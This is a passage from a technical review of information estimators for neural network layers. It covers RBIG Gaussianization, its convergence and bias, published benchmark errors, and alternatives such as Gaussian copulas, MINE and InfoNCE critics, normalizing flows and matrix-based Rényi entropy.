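Laparra and colleagues avoid the subtraction by Gaussianizing the input and the layer separately before joining them. Let X′ = g(X) and R′ = h(R) be the two Gaussianized vectors, where g and h are separate runs of RBIG. Both maps are invertible, so I(X′;R′) = I(X;R). Applying the identity to X′ and R′ gives

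T([X′,R′]) = I(X;R) + T(X′) + T(R′).

If both runs have converged, T(X′) and T(R′) are zero and

I(X;R) = T([X′,R′]).

A third run of RBIG on the stacked vector [X′,R′] measures the right side of the equation. The first two runs removed the dependence within X and within R, so the remaining T is the dependence between them.

Suppose the input consists of two Gaussian pixels with correlation 0.9, and the layer copies them with independent noise of variance 0.01. Subtracting the total correlations of the input and the layer from that of the stacked vector gives 7.86 − 1.20 − 1.14 = 5.52 bits. The other method first uses PCA to rotate the input and the layer by 45 degrees each, then rescales them. The stacked vector then has four standard Gaussian entries with only two dependent pairs. The pixel sums of the input and layer share 3.79 bits, and their pixel differences share 1.73 bits, which also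 adds up to 5.52 bits.

With exact entropies, the two routes give the same result. With samples, stacking is better when I is small compared with T(X) and T(R), but any T that the first two runs fail to remove counts as mutual information. Leaving 1 bit in each vector therefore makes the estimate 2 bits too high. Errors in the one-dimensional entropies also accumulate over the third run, even if X and R are independent.

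The walk-through gives the stacked formula, but the toolbox computes mutual information from separate entropies by default. The function for it in the RBIG notebook on information measures fits separate models to X, R and [X,R] and returns H(X) + H(R) − H(X,R), which again means subtracting large numbers. To get the stacked estimate, a researcher has to transform the two datasets, join them and fit a third model to the joined data.

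### Measuring a network layer by layer

These pieces combine into a procedure for a whole network:

1. Draw N inputs from the dataset. Rodríguez and colleagues used 500,000 image patches of 16 by 16 pixels for their model of the path from the retina to the visual cortex.
2. Decide how much noise to add and where it enters. Rodríguez and colleagues put noise into every layer of the model and set its strength so that the model reproduced how well people detect and discriminate contrast. They note that earlier studies had set the noise at 5% of the signal's range in each layer purely for convenience.
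3. Run each input through the network with a fresh draw of the noise, and store the input X and the noisy response of every layer.
4. Gaussianize X. All the layers can share this run.
5. Gaussianize the noisy response R of one layer. The running total of this step is T(R), so the redundancy of the layer comes for free.
6. Stack the two Gaussianized vectors, pairing each response with its own input, and Gaussianize the result. The running total is the estimate of I(X;R).
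7. Repeat the last two operations for the other layers. A network with five layers takes 11 runs of RBIG instead of 15, because of the shared run for X.
8. Repeat everything with new inputs and new noise to see how much the estimates vary. Rodríguez and colleagues also compared random rotations with principal components, which should give the same answer if both have converged.

Shuffling the pairing in operation 6, so that each response is next to the Gaussianized input of a different image, provides a control for bias. The true mutual information is then zero, so any nonzero estimate from the third run is bias. This control takes little compute because the first two Gaussianizations don't depend on the pairing, and only the third has to run again.

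The third run is the hardest because the stacked vector has as many dimensions as the input and the layer combined. In the study by Rodríguez and colleagues, the vector has 512 dimensions for a layer with 256 responses. For a layer of 512 units in a classifier of 784-pixel images, it has 1,296.

For the information about a continuous target Y, the target simply takes the place of X. Laparra and colleagues did this with a network that predicts air temperature at three heights from satellite measurements. The clean responses may then be enough, since a layer does not usually determine the target exactly. A class label has only a few possible values, so RBIG cannot Gaussianize it. One way around this is to write

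I(R;Y) = H(R) − Σ p(y) H(R|Y=y)

and get each joint entropy as the sum of the marginal entropies minus T. This requires one run for the whole dataset and one for each class. It also brings back the subtraction, and each class has only a fraction of the samples.

### What the procedure returns for a noiseless layer

Without noise, the mutual information between a continuous input and a deterministic layer is generally infinite, but the procedure still returns a finite number. The simplest possible layer illustrates why.

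Let X be a single Gaussian variable and let the layer have one unit that computes any strictly increasing function of it. Gaussianization depends only on the order of the values, which the function preserves, so X′ and R′ are identical. The stacked vector is (z, z), with a correlation of 1. By the formula for Gaussian pairs, a 30-degree rotation removes −½ log₂(1 − 0.75) = 1 bit. The rotated units are 1.37z and 0.37z, and the next step Gaussianizes both back to z. Every further step therefore also removes 1 bit, but T never falls.

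With noise of standard deviation σ on a unit whose clean response has a variance of 1, the true value is ½ log₂(1 + 1/σ²) and the total levels off there. The table assumes exact one-dimensional entropies and 30-degree rotations throughout:

| Noise added to the unit (standard deviation) | True I (bits) | Total after 5 steps | After 10 steps | After 20 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
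| 0.1 | 3.33 | 3.26 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| 0.01 | 6.64 | 4.93 | 6.64 | 6.64 | 6.64 |
| None | Infinite | 5 | 10 | 20 | 100 |

In the last row, the estimate in bits equals the number of steps. Random rotations give the same result on average, because the mean of −log₂|cos 2θ| over all angles is exactly 1 bit. If the loop were set to stop only when the removed T drops to zero, it would never stop, so the result depends on the maximum number of steps the researcher allowed.

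PCA makes the problem harder to notice. It rotates by 45 degrees, which turns (z, z) into √2·z and a constant zero. The entropy of a constant is minus infinity, but software returns a finite number that depends on its narrowest bin or on rounding. If the two copies differ only by rounding errors of about 10⁻¹⁶, the estimate reaches roughly 50 bits in one step. Later steps may then remove nothing more, so the run looks as if it has converged.

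Running more steps therefore reveals an infinite value with random rotations but not necessarily with PCA, whereas changing the noise works with both. Once the noise is small, halving its standard deviation adds 1 bit for every independent direction in which the response varies. If an estimate from supposedly noise-free responses barely changes when a researcher adds a tiny amount of noise, some other source of imprecision, such as the bin width, was already determining its value.

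T itself is also generally infinite for a noiseless layer with more units than the input has coordinates, because the layer's responses lie on a surface of lower dimension. RBIG still returns a finite total. In the simplest case, a layer with two identical Gaussian units, the calculation is the same as above, and the estimated T again grows by 1 bit with every 30-degree step.

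## How accurate the Gaussianization estimates are

RBIG gives the exact T if the one-dimensional entropies are exact and the loop runs until the units are independent. Neither condition holds with a finite sample. We can measure the resulting error only on data for which a formula gives the true T and I, and RBIG's own developers ran the main tests of this kind.

### Benchmarks with known answers

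In the 2011 paper that introduced RBIG, Laparra and colleagues estimated T for variables that were independent until rotated. They used 10,000 samples in up to 10 dimensions and repeated each setting ten times. In 10 dimensions, the estimates were 3.45 bits for Gaussian data (true value 3.40), 5.8 bits for uniform data (true value 6.24), and 12.7 bits for a mixture of exponential and Gaussian variables (true value 13.3). The Gaussian estimates were slightly too high in every dimension from 3 to 10, while the uniform ones were too low from 6 dimensions on. For uniform data in two dimensions, a plain histogram gave an estimate closer to the true value than RBIG did.

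The 2020 preprint by Laparra and colleagues goes up to 100 dimensions, with five trials per setting. It adds Student distributions, which look like Gaussians with heavier tails, especially when the number of degrees of freedom, ν, is small. The table gives the average error in T as a percentage of the true value, for 10,000 samples. The last column is for an estimator that assumes the data are Gaussian.

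| Distribution | Dimensions | RBIG (%) | Nearest neighbours (%) | Gaussian formula (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 3 | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.63 |
| Gaussian | 10 | 0.97 | 23.48 | 0.27 |
| Gaussian | 100 | 1.55 | 52.78 | 0.41 |
| Uniform, linearly mixed | 3 | 1.70 | 1.80 | 16.80 |
| Uniform, linearly mixed | 10 | 8.30 | 27.20 | 11.00 |
| Uniform, linearly mixed | 100 | 7.50 | 57.80 | 15.50 |
| Student, ν = 3 | 3 | 7.01 | 13.55 | 94.03 |
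| Student, ν = 3 | 10 | 32.93 | 16.73 | 67.32 |
| Student, ν = 3 | 100 | 12.71 | 17.41 | 21.12 |
| Student, ν = 20 | 3 | 88.27 | over 100 | 48.56 |
| Student, ν = 20 | 10 | 3.05 | 11.86 | 10.51 |
| Student, ν = 20 | 100 | 1.31 | 35.56 | 3.43 |

RBIG is clearly more accurate than nearest neighbours in 100 dimensions, except for the heaviest tails, where the gap is small. The preprint's own table contradicts its claim that only the Gaussian formula, on Gaussian data, does better than RBIG. For ν = 3, nearest neighbours had about half RBIG's error in 10 dimensions, and 12% error against RBIG's 18% in 50 dimensions.

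Errors in mutual information are larger:

| Distribution | Dimensions | RBIG (%) | Nearest neighbours (%) | Gaussian formula (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 3 | 10.6 | 26.0 | 9.2 |
| Gaussian | 10 | 9.6 | 76.3 | 23.7 |
| Gaussian | 100 | 11.7 | 107.2 | 42.6 |
| Student, ν = 3 | 3 | 35.7 | 95.3 | 63.7 |
| Student, ν = 3 | 10 | 22.3 | 2.7 | 18.1 |
| Student, ν = 3 | 100 | 15.3 | 98.7 | 65.7 |
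| Student, ν = 20 | 3 | 73.6 | 194.2 | 14.6 |
| Student, ν = 20 | 10 | 40.0 | 108.8 | 29.7 |
| Student, ν = 20 | 100 | 37.2 | 128.3 | 43.8 |

An estimate of zero would have an error of exactly 100%, so the nearest-neighbour estimates are useless in several of these rows. But the comparison is somewhat unfair to neighbour methods. Laparra and colleagues ran the other estimators with their default settings and computed I by subtracting entropies, which magnifies errors, whereas they used the stacked method for RBIG. They also left out KSG, the neighbour estimator designed to make those errors cancel.

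### When a large percentage is a small amount

RBIG's largest relative errors in both tables, 88% for T and 74% for I, are for the three-dimensional Student distribution with ν = 20, where the true values are tiny. The T of a Student vector comes from the correlations between its units and from the tendency of all units to be extreme at the same time. For three units with ν = 20, this tendency contributes only 0.0035 nats. The preprint describes correlations between 0 and 0.1, which add about 0.005 nats. The true T is therefore about 0.009 nats, so an error of 88% is less than 0.01 nats. If the two vectors in the test of I are halves of one six-dimensional Student vector of this kind, the true I is about 0.02 nats, and the 74% error is also negligible.

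(The preprint's appendix prints a formula for the Student T with wrong arguments in two places. It would give about 0.14 nats here, so the figures above come from the Student entropies instead. The misprint probably did not affect the benchmark. The Gaussian formula misses only the 0.0035 nats from the tails, which is about 40% of 0.009 nats, and its reported error is 49%. Measured against 0.14 nats, it would have been about 96%.)

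Small true values don't explain the other large percentage errors. With 10 units and ν = 3, the tails alone contribute 0.88 nats to T, so a 33% error is at least 0.29 nats. For I between two 100-dimensional halves of a Student vector with ν = 20, the tails contribute 0.6 nats, so a 37% error is at least 0.2 nats.

Small percentage errors can also be misleading when T is large. If a layer's T is 200 bits, a 1.5% error is 3 bits, which may be more than the difference between two neighbouring layers.

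### Malo's test in 27 dimensions

Malo, one of RBIG's developers, tested estimates of I on synthetic data that resemble the color image patches in his vision study. He generated 27 independent Student variables and mixed them linearly. A simple model of a sensory system then undid the mixing, turned each variable into a uniform one of width A, and added uniform noise of width a. The noisy units are independent, so the true information is a sum over units, each contributing

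log₂(A/a) + (a/2A) log₂ e bits

when a is smaller than A. Malo also tested a simpler case, with a Gaussian source, Gaussian noise and no transform. The table gives errors in percent for the stacked method and for an improved version of the Kozachenko-Leonenko neighbour estimator:

| Samples | ν = 3, stacked | ν = 3, neighbours | ν = 100, stacked | ν = 100, neighbours | Gaussian, stacked | Gaussian, neighbours |
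|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 24 | 58 | 15 | 20 | 24 | 6 |
| 4,000 | 5 | 56 | 5 | 21 | 16 | 6 |
| 10,000 | 4 | 55 | 9 | 21 | 10 | 6 |
| 40,000 | 12 | 53 | 23 | 20 | 7 | 6 |

Malo chose the stacked method for his study because it did best on heavy-tailed data, which natural images resemble. Subtracting three separate values of T gave errors of 16% to 40% for ν = 3. Subtraction was more accurate for the Gaussian source, with an error of 3% at 40,000 samples compared with 7% for stacking.

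The column for ν = 100 is the most worrying. A consistent estimator's error shrinks to zero as the sample grows, but here the error rises from 5% with 4,000 samples to 23% with 40,000. The standard deviations of 2 and 3 points are far too small to explain the difference. The errors for ν = 3 and ν = 4 fall and then rise.

Malo reports the size of each error but not its sign. One simple explanation for the errors is that the estimate drifts steadily in one direction as the sample grows and crosses the true value, so the error is small near the crossing. For ν = 100, the errors could be +15%, +5%, −9% and −23%, or the same numbers with opposite signs. The 5% error would then be a coincidence of sample size, and it would be wrong to quote it as the method's accuracy.

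Heavy tails cannot be the cause, because a Student variable with ν = 100 is almost Gaussian. The error does fall in the Gaussian test, which has a nearly identical source but different responses and noise, so the uniform responses and the sharp edges of the uniform noise are more likely causes.

The test covered only four sample sizes, so it can't prove that RBIG is inconsistent; the error could start falling again beyond 40,000 samples. But Malo's main measurements used 500,000 samples, more than twelve times the largest size tested. He repeated each measurement ten times, and the agreement between repeats shows only that the random error is small.

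### Two errors with opposite signs

An RBIG estimate of T is the sum of many small estimates. According to the journal version by Laparra and colleagues, the total error grows linearly with the number of one-dimensional estimates. For example, RBIG with 27 units and 50 steps estimates 1,350 entropies. With 100 bins and 10,000 samples, an uncorrected histogram estimate of each entropy is about 0.005 nats too low. RBIG subtracts these entropies from a constant, so T comes out about 6.7 nats too high. Random errors, however, partly cancel, and if they are independent, their total grows only with the square root of the number of estimates.

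Stopping early causes the opposite error. Any dependence left in the final vector is missing from the running total, so T comes out too low. Running more steps reduces this error but increases the first. *Non-iterative Gaussianization* (2022) notes that no theoretically optimal stopping criterion exists, so the user has to choose the number of steps or a rule of thumb for when to stop.

The signs of the errors in the 2011 tests fit this account. PCA removes all the dependence in Gaussian data in one step, so the method misses none of it, and the estimates for these data were slightly too high. Rotated uniform data need many steps, and most of the estimates for them were too low. The sign of the error in I is harder to predict, because dependence left over from the first two runs raises the estimate.

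The two errors can also cancel. On Gaussian data in 100 dimensions, RBIG's error in I was 11.7%, while the Gaussian formula, which is the correct model there, had an error of 42.6%. With N samples and vectors of p and q units, chance correlations in the sample make that formula overestimate I by about pq/(2N) nats on average, or 0.5 nats for two 100-unit vectors and 10,000 samples. The same correlations affect RBIG, but its error may have been smaller by luck, because it stopped before including all of them in its estimate.

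### How many steps random rotations need

Draxler, Kühmichel and colleagues at Heidelberg University (2023) worked out how the number of steps depends on the number of dimensions D in *On the Convergence Rate of Gaussianization with Random Rotations*. They had no part in developing RBIG, but they studied convergence, so their work is not an independent test of estimates of T or I.

Their first theorem says that exactly fitting a D-dimensional Gaussian with random rotations takes at least (D+1)/2 steps. The proof counts parameters:

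1. A covariance matrix is symmetric, so it has D(D+1)/2 free values.
2. For Gaussian data, Gaussianizing a unit only means rescaling it. Each step therefore fits D values, one per unit.
3. The rotations are random, so they contribute no fitted values. The chance that one of them happens to line up with the axes of the covariance matrix is zero.
4. L steps fit at most L·D values, so L·D must be at least D(D+1)/2, and L at least (D+1)/2.

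The stacked vector for two layers of 256 units has D = 512. Its covariance matrix has 131,328 free values and each step fits 512 of them, so RBIG needs at least 257 steps. Gaussianizing the two halves beforehand hardly helps, because the first random rotation mixes them again. The minimum also assumes that all the scalings are optimized together, whereas RBIG sets them one step at a time and generally only approaches the Gaussian.

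A second theorem describes how quickly it does so. For Gaussian data that are already close to the target, the printed version is

E[loss after L steps] ≤ (1 − 2/(D+2))ᴸ · (initial loss).

The loss is the divergence from the standard Gaussian, which equals T once every unit has unit variance. As printed, the inequality implies that RBIG converges at least this fast. But the proof ends with ≥, and Draxler and colleagues use the result to derive a minimum number of steps, so the printed sign is the wrong way round for their argument.

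The two sides are nearly equal close to convergence, as a short calculation shows. If the covariance matrix is the identity plus a small matrix E whose diagonal sums to zero, then T is about a quarter of the sum of all squared entries of E, in nats. Rescaling the units after a rotation removes a quarter of the sum of the squared diagonal entries. On average, a random rotation puts a fraction 2/(D+2) of the total sum of squares on the diagonal, so each step removes that fraction of the remaining T.

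For D = 512, a typical step adds 0.39% of the remaining T to the estimate. After 100 steps, the default maximum in the current toolbox, about 68% of T would still be uncounted, and getting down to 1% would take about 1,180 steps. A stopping rule can easily end the run too soon. For 10,000 samples, the toolbox's optional setting gives a tolerance of 0.0145 nats, and a typical step falls below that while 3.7 nats are still uncounted.

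In experiments on Gaussian data with 10 to 128 dimensions, Draxler and colleagues confirmed that the number of steps grows linearly with dimension. Far from convergence, most cases progressed more slowly than the formula predicts, and a few progressed faster.

The number of steps stayed roughly constant as the dimension grew when the extra variables all depended on the same small set of variables, because mixtures of such variables are far from Gaussian and each step can remove more non-Gaussian structure. It again grew linearly when every new variable depended on all the previous ones. For images of handwritten digits, the number grew until the images reached about 10 by 10 pixels and then levelled off, probably because the extra pixels in larger images largely repeat their neighbours. These images came from a generative model fitted to real digits, since computing the loss requires a known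 entropy. A layer with many redundant units might likewise need fewer steps than its width suggests.

### What principal components solve

With PCA, one step is enough for Gaussian data in any number of dimensions, and Draxler and colleagues agree. The 131,328 values don't prevent this, because PCA computes the rotation from the data.

The gain is smaller for other distributions. In the 2011 tests by Laparra and colleagues, Gaussianizing rotated uniform data in 16 dimensions took 139 steps on average with random rotations, 73 with PCA and 22 with ICA, but the ICA runs took over an hour and the others less than a second. Most real data have no set of axes along which the units are independent, so Gaussianizing them takes more than one step whatever rotation is used.

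Fitting the rotation to the data can also cause overfitting. Draxler and colleagues drew 60,000 samples from a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions, matching the number and dimension of the images in CIFAR-10, and searched for a direction with an unusual histogram. They found one with two clear peaks, although the underlying distribution is Gaussian in every direction. RBIG would count those peaks as dependence.

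PCA picks up chance correlations, even though it doesn't search for peaks. For D independent Gaussian units and N samples, it gives a spurious T of about D(D−1)/(4N) nats. With 512 units, that is about 6.6 nats for 10,000 samples and 0.13 nats for 500,000. A random rotation picks up only a small part of this at each step. Draxler and colleagues expect fitted rotations to work well in the early steps, when the data are far from Gaussian, and to do harm near the end. That suggests starting with PCA and switching to random rotations later.

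### Checks on a real network

The true value for a real layer is unknown, but a researcher can still check the estimate in several ways, using the same software settings, sample size and noise as the main measurement.

1. **Shuffled pairs.** The true I is then zero, but with PCA and two 256-unit vectors, chance correlations alone give about 3.3 nats for 10,000 samples and 0.07 nats for 500,000, by the formula pq/(2N). A result well above that points to errors in the one-dimensional entropies or to dependence left over from the first two runs. Subtracting the shuffled value from the real one is only a rough correction, because the error may be different when the vectors are dependent. The benchmarks by Laparra and colleagues and by Malo all use dependent data, so they don't cover this case.

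2. **Gaussian data with the same covariance.** The researcher measures the covariance of the joined input and response, draws Gaussian samples with that covariance, and compares the estimate with the exact value. PCA makes this test too easy, so it is worth repeating with random rotations. A harder version applies a known invertible nonlinear map to each of the two Gaussian vectors, mixing its units. This leaves I unchanged but forces RBIG to remove non-Gaussian dependence.

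3. **A curve over sample size.** The researcher repeats the estimate with, say, an eighth, a quarter and half of the data. If it is still moving at the full sample size, the spread between repeats understates the error. Malo and Laparra and colleagues plotted or tabulated such curves for synthetic data. On real data the error itself is unknown, but a steady drift like the one suspected for ν = 100 would still be visible in the estimate.

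4. **Different rotations and more steps.** PCA and random rotations should agree, and doubling the number of steps should change little. If random rotations give a much lower value, they have probably stopped too early, or PCA has counted chance correlations. The shuffled pairs help to tell which. The 2011 paper made this comparison on synthetic data and Rodríguez and colleagues made it on their vision model.

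## Other estimators for high-dimensional layers

An estimator that makes different assumptions can be used to check RBIG as well as replace it. It might reveal an error that every RBIG run shares, which changing the rotations or the sample size cannot do.

### Gaussian copulas

Replacing each unit's values with their ranks leaves only the dependence between the units, which statisticians call the copula. The Gaussian-copula estimate assumes that each unit is a smooth, invertible function of one coordinate of a Gaussian vector. If that vector has unit variances and the correlation matrix Σ, then

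T(R) = −½ log det Σ,

because functions of single units leave T unchanged.

Singh and Póczos (2017), in *Nonparanormal Information Estimation*, compare three estimates of Σ. One Gaussianizes each unit from its ranks and computes the correlations. The other two convert rank correlations into Gaussian ones, using 2 sin(πρ/6) for Spearman's ρ and sin(πτ/2) for Kendall's τ. For the Spearman version, they prove that the mean squared error is at most proportional to n²/N for n units and N samples, provided the smallest eigenvalue of Σ is bounded away from zero. For 512 units, n² is about 262,000, so the method needs many samples, but the number needed does not grow exponentially with width.

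The copula estimate Gaussianizes the units and measures their correlations, which is close to a single PCA step of RBIG. RBIG continues after that step, but the copula estimate misses any remaining dependence, so with exact correlations it never overestimates T. It gives zero for the three Gaussian units with linked signs, whose T is 1 bit. For ten uncorrelated Student variables with three degrees of freedom, it misses the 0.88 nats that come from their tendency to be extreme together. ReLU units violate the estimate's assumption because a unit with many identical zeros cannot be an invertible function of a Gaussian variable.

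Very strong dependence is also a problem for the rank methods, because the ranks of two units become identical before their correlation reaches 1. In simulations by Singh and Póczos, this made the rank methods worse than the plain Gaussian formula only when the correlation was above about 0.99.

### Neural critics

Mutual Information Neural Estimation (MINE) trains a network, called the critic, to distinguish real pairs of an input and its response from shuffled pairs. The critic assigns a number c(x,r) to each pair, and training maximizes the right side of

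I(X;R) ≥ E[c(x,r)] − log E′[exp c(x,r)],

where E averages over real pairs and E′ over shuffled ones. The two sides are equal when c is the logarithm of p(x,r)/p(x)p(r), plus any constant. The method needs no density for either vector, so it also works with ReLU units and class labels.

A few shuffled pairs with very large c can dominate the second average and make the estimate fluctuate strongly. The logarithm of a sample average is also too low on average, which pushes the estimate up, so it is no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound. The SMILE variant limits c to a fixed range in the second term, which reduces the fluctuations but adds bias.

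InfoNCE instead compares each real pair with the other pairings in a batch of b examples:

I(X;R) ≥ E[ (1/b) Σᵢ log( exp c(xᵢ,rᵢ) / ((1/b) Σⱼ exp c(xᵢ,rⱼ)) ) ].

The sum in InfoNCE's denominator includes the real pair, so for a batch of size b, the fraction is at most b and the estimate is at most log b. A batch of 128 limits the estimate to 7 bits, and reaching 20 bits requires a batch of over a million. InfoNCE is more stable than MINE, but when the true value is above log b, the estimate levels off with no indication that it is too low.

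Abdelaleem and colleagues add checks that apply to any critic of this kind. Their critic maps each vector to a short list of numbers, its embedding, and multiplies the two lists together. The protocol works as follows:

1. Train the critic and compute the estimate on held-out data after each pass. This value rises, then collapses once the critic overfits. Choose the pass where it peaks, but report the estimate on the training data from that pass.
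2. Lengthen the embeddings until the estimate stops rising.
3. Split the data into γ equal parts, for γ from 1 to 10, and repeat the estimate on each part.
4. If the average estimate changes linearly with γ, extend the line to γ = 0, which stands for infinite data. The scatter between parts gives the error bar.
5. If the relation is clearly curved, report that the estimate failed.

The main test used two vectors of 500 coordinates. Fixed random networks generated each vector from ten hidden variables, and the two sets of hidden variables shared 4 bits of mutual information. With only 256 samples, the extrapolated InfoNCE estimate was close to 4 bits. When the true value was 8 bits, InfoNCE levelled off near 7 bits, and SMILE greatly overestimated the value with large samples. A version of SMILE with random, regularized embeddings remained accurate.

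On pairs of noisy digit images that share only their class, the protocol estimated 3.13 ± 0.12 bits from 16,384 samples, and the true value is about 3.3 bits. Abdelaleem and colleagues acknowledge that the checks can fail, because a critic that is too simple can give a straight line and still produce a wrong estimate.

### Why hidden dimension matters more than width

The ideal critic depends only on the ratio p(x,r)/p(x)p(r). If all the dependence between two vectors passes through ten hidden variables on each side, this ratio is a function of those 20 numbers, however many coordinates the vectors have. A density-based estimator has to model every coordinate, including variation that the vectors do not share, whereas a critic can ignore that variation once it has found the hidden variables. Extra coordinates can even help, because they provide more information about the same variables.

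A rough calculation for Gaussian variables shows how the number of samples needed to detect dependence grows with dimension. If I nats of mutual information are split equally among d weakly correlated pairs of hidden variables, each squared correlation is about 2I/d. Among N samples, the strongest chance correlation between combinations of the hidden variables has a square of order d/N. The real correlations are detectable only if 2I/d exceeds d/N, so N must be at least of order d²/I. Abdelaleem and colleagues derive the same scaling from random matrix theory. Measuring the dependence accurately takes more samples than detecting it.

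They tested the argument by holding the width at 500 coordinates and the information at 4 bits while changing the number of hidden variables:

| Hidden variables per vector | Information per pair (bits) | Correlation per pair | Result with InfoNCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.4 | 0.65 | Approaches 4 bits with fewer than 500 samples |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.23 | Recovers only part of it, even with about 100,000 samples |
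| 500 | 0.008 | 0.11 | No reliable estimate with about 100,000 samples |

The critic still has to find the hidden variables, which takes many samples for natural images. On noisy pairs from CIFAR-10, estimates from a network trained from scratch were still rising at about 100,000 samples. With a frozen network pretrained on images, the estimates settled quickly at about 3 bits.

The hidden dimension of a layer depends on which information is being measured. Information about a label with ten classes is low-dimensional in a layer of any width. Information about the input can be spread over every direction in which the responses vary by more than the noise, so a result for 256 samples and ten hidden variables is weak evidence about I(X;R) in a layer that uses hundreds of directions.

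### Normalizing flows

A normalizing flow is an invertible network whose Jacobian determinant is cheap to compute. Butakov, Tolmachev and colleagues (2024), in *Mutual Information Estimation via Normalizing Flows*, pass each of two vectors through its own flow, which leaves the mutual information unchanged. They train both flows together so that the joined output is as close as possible to a Gaussian in which each coordinate of one vector is correlated with at most one coordinate of the other. With correlations ρⱼ,

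I(X;R) = −½ Σⱼ log(1 − ρⱼ²).

For the two Gaussian pixels that a layer copies with noise, the squared correlations are 1.9/1.91 for the sum of the pixels and 0.1/0.11 for their difference. The formula gives 3.79 + 1.73 = 5.52 bits, the same result as RBIG's stacked method gives.

Both methods Gaussianize each vector separately. Butakov and colleagues explain that a single flow for the joined vector could mix the two vectors and change the mutual information between them. RBIG mixes them only in its third run, after Gaussianizing each one. Instead of a third run, the flow method trains the separate maps by gradient descent until a Gaussian describes the remaining dependence.

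Transforming two variables separately cannot make every joint distribution Gaussian. For example, suppose one variable is Gaussian and the other is the same number with a random sign. Each is Gaussian and their correlation is zero, so the formula gives zero, but the true information is infinite. When each output is Gaussian but the two are not jointly Gaussian, the formula gives a lower bound on the information. A random rotation in RBIG's third run would reveal the dependence in this example, because the rotated variables are not Gaussian.

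Butakov and colleagues tested their flow-based method with 10,000 samples on synthetic images of up to 32 by 32 pixels. They report that its estimates agreed well with the true values, which ranged from 0 to 10 nats. They also tested a weighted nearest-neighbour estimator on uniform data with the same range of true values. Its typical error was 1.0 nat with four coordinates per vector and 127.9 nats with eight. Flows keep every coordinate, so Abdelaleem and colleagues argue that flows need enough samples for the full width and cannot exploit a small hidden dimension.

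### Matrix-based Rényi entropy

Sánchez Giraldo, Rao and Príncipe proposed an entropy that needs neither a density nor a trained network. It starts from the similarity of every pair of samples, usually exp(−‖rᵢ − rⱼ‖²/2s²), where s is the kernel width. Dividing the N by N table of similarities by N gives a Gram matrix A, whose eigenvalues λᵢ are never negative and add up to 1. They can therefore take the place of probabilities in Rényi's generalization of entropy:

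S(A) = log₂(Σ λᵢ^α) / (1 − α).

As α approaches 1, this entropy becomes −Σ λᵢ log₂ λᵢ, and researchers often use α = 1.01. To get a joint entropy, they multiply the Gram matrices of the two vectors entry by entry and rescale the result so that its eigenvalues add up to 1. Mutual information is then S(A) + S(B) − S(A,B). Total correlation is the sum of the entropies of single units minus their joint entropy, which comes from the same product taken over all the units.

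If all samples coincide, S is zero. If they form m tight, well-separated clusters of equal size, S is log₂ m, and if every sample is far from the rest, S is log₂ N. The measure is therefore a smooth version of binning, with the kernel width in place of the bin width. When the kernel is very narrow, I and T reach the same upper limits as with kernel density estimates, even if the vectors or units are independent.

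Even with unlimited data, the kernel-based estimate does not generally converge to Shannon's mutual information, and simply rescaling the responses changes it. A kernel width that suits a layer with few units is too narrow for a layer with many. Adjusting the width for each layer avoids this problem, but differences between layers may then reflect the adjustment rule. The method is better suited to comparing how responses cluster at a stated resolution than to estimating information in bits.

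### Total correlation from mutual information terms

The identity that gives I from three values of T can also be used to write T as a sum of mutual information terms, by splitting a layer into two groups of units and then splitting the groups until each contains one unit.

Cheng, Hao and Carin (2020), in *Estimating Total Correlation with Mutual Information Bounds*, compared two ways of repeating this split. The line-like path adds one unit at a time, and the tree-like path halves the groups until only single units remain. Both need n − 1 mutual information terms. On four Gaussian variables with a T of 2 to 10 nats, lower bounds such as MINE and InfoNCE did better along the tree, where the two vectors in each term have similar sizes.

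That result may not hold for wide layers. Suppose 20 units are independent, and each of another 20 shares 1 bit with its own partner in the first group. Splitting the units into these two groups gives one term of 20 bits, but an InfoNCE estimate with a batch of 64 can be at most 6 bits. Adding the units one by one gives 20 terms of 1 bit each, all below that limit.

Errors add up along either path. For 512 units, a shortfall of 0.05 nats in each of the 511 terms makes T about 26 nats too low. Lower bounds tend to err in the same direction, whereas independent random errors of the same size would add up to only about 1.1 nats. *Multimodal Classification via Total Correlation Maximization* (2026) avoids the sum by extending MINE to T with a single critic, which compares real vectors with vectors of independent components. But the average of exp c is very hard to estimate when T is large.

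Safaai (2026), in *Amortized Vine Copulas for High-Dimensional Density and Information Estimation*, splits T into terms for pairs of units. For three units,

T = I(r₁;r₂) + I(r₂;r₃) + I(r₁;r₃|r₂).

A layer of n units has n(n−1)/2 such terms. A single pretrained network estimates all of them on a grid of 64 by 64 cells, which limits each term to about 4.16 nats. The method assumes that the dependence between r₁ and r₃ has the same form for every value of r₂. The units with linked signs violate this assumption because the relation between two of them reverses with the sign of the third. This relation vanishes when averaged over both signs, so the method would give a T of zero.

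Safaai reports an average error in T of 0.187 nats on 50-variable chains in which only neighbours depend on each other directly. The error for KSG was 0.201 nats, and the difference is within the random error. If the chains had the neighbour correlation of 0.7 used in the speed tests, the true T is 16.5 nats and both errors are about 1%. But both methods were given the chain structure and needed only 49 two-variable estimates, so the test doesn't show how well either would estimate T for a layer whose structure is unknown.

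### Benchmarks across methods

Foresti and colleagues compared nearest-neighbour methods, neural critics and MINDE, which computes information from a diffusion model trained to remove noise from data. Their team includes developers of MINDE and of the flow estimator. They found that no method was best in every case. With one to three coordinates per vector, nearest neighbours generally beat the critics, especially when the true information was high.

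They also paired images of the same class, so that the true value was known. The table gives the errors in nats when it was 2.3:

| Method | Digit images, 784 pixels | CIFAR-10, compressed to 16 numbers | CIFAR-10, compressed to 512 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| KSG | Too slow | 0.00 | Too slow |
| MINE | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| InfoNCE | Too slow | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| MINDE, conditional version | 0.51 | 0.12 | Unstable |

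The critics failed on uncompressed CIFAR-10 images, so Foresti and colleagues recommend compressing the data first, even for neural methods. The tiny errors suggest that the compressed images already separated the classes cleanly, making this an easy test. Compression can only lower the true information, and Abdelaleem and colleagues warn that compressing each vector separately can discard a weak signal that the two share.

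MINDE did better at very high values. With 64 coordinates per vector and a true value of 128 nats, it recovered about 100 nats for Gaussian data but only 50 after a transformation that made every coordinate uniform. The transformation changes neither the mutual information nor the copula, so the drop came entirely from the changed distributions of the individual coordinates. Gaussianizing each coordinate first would have reversed the transformation and prevented the drop.

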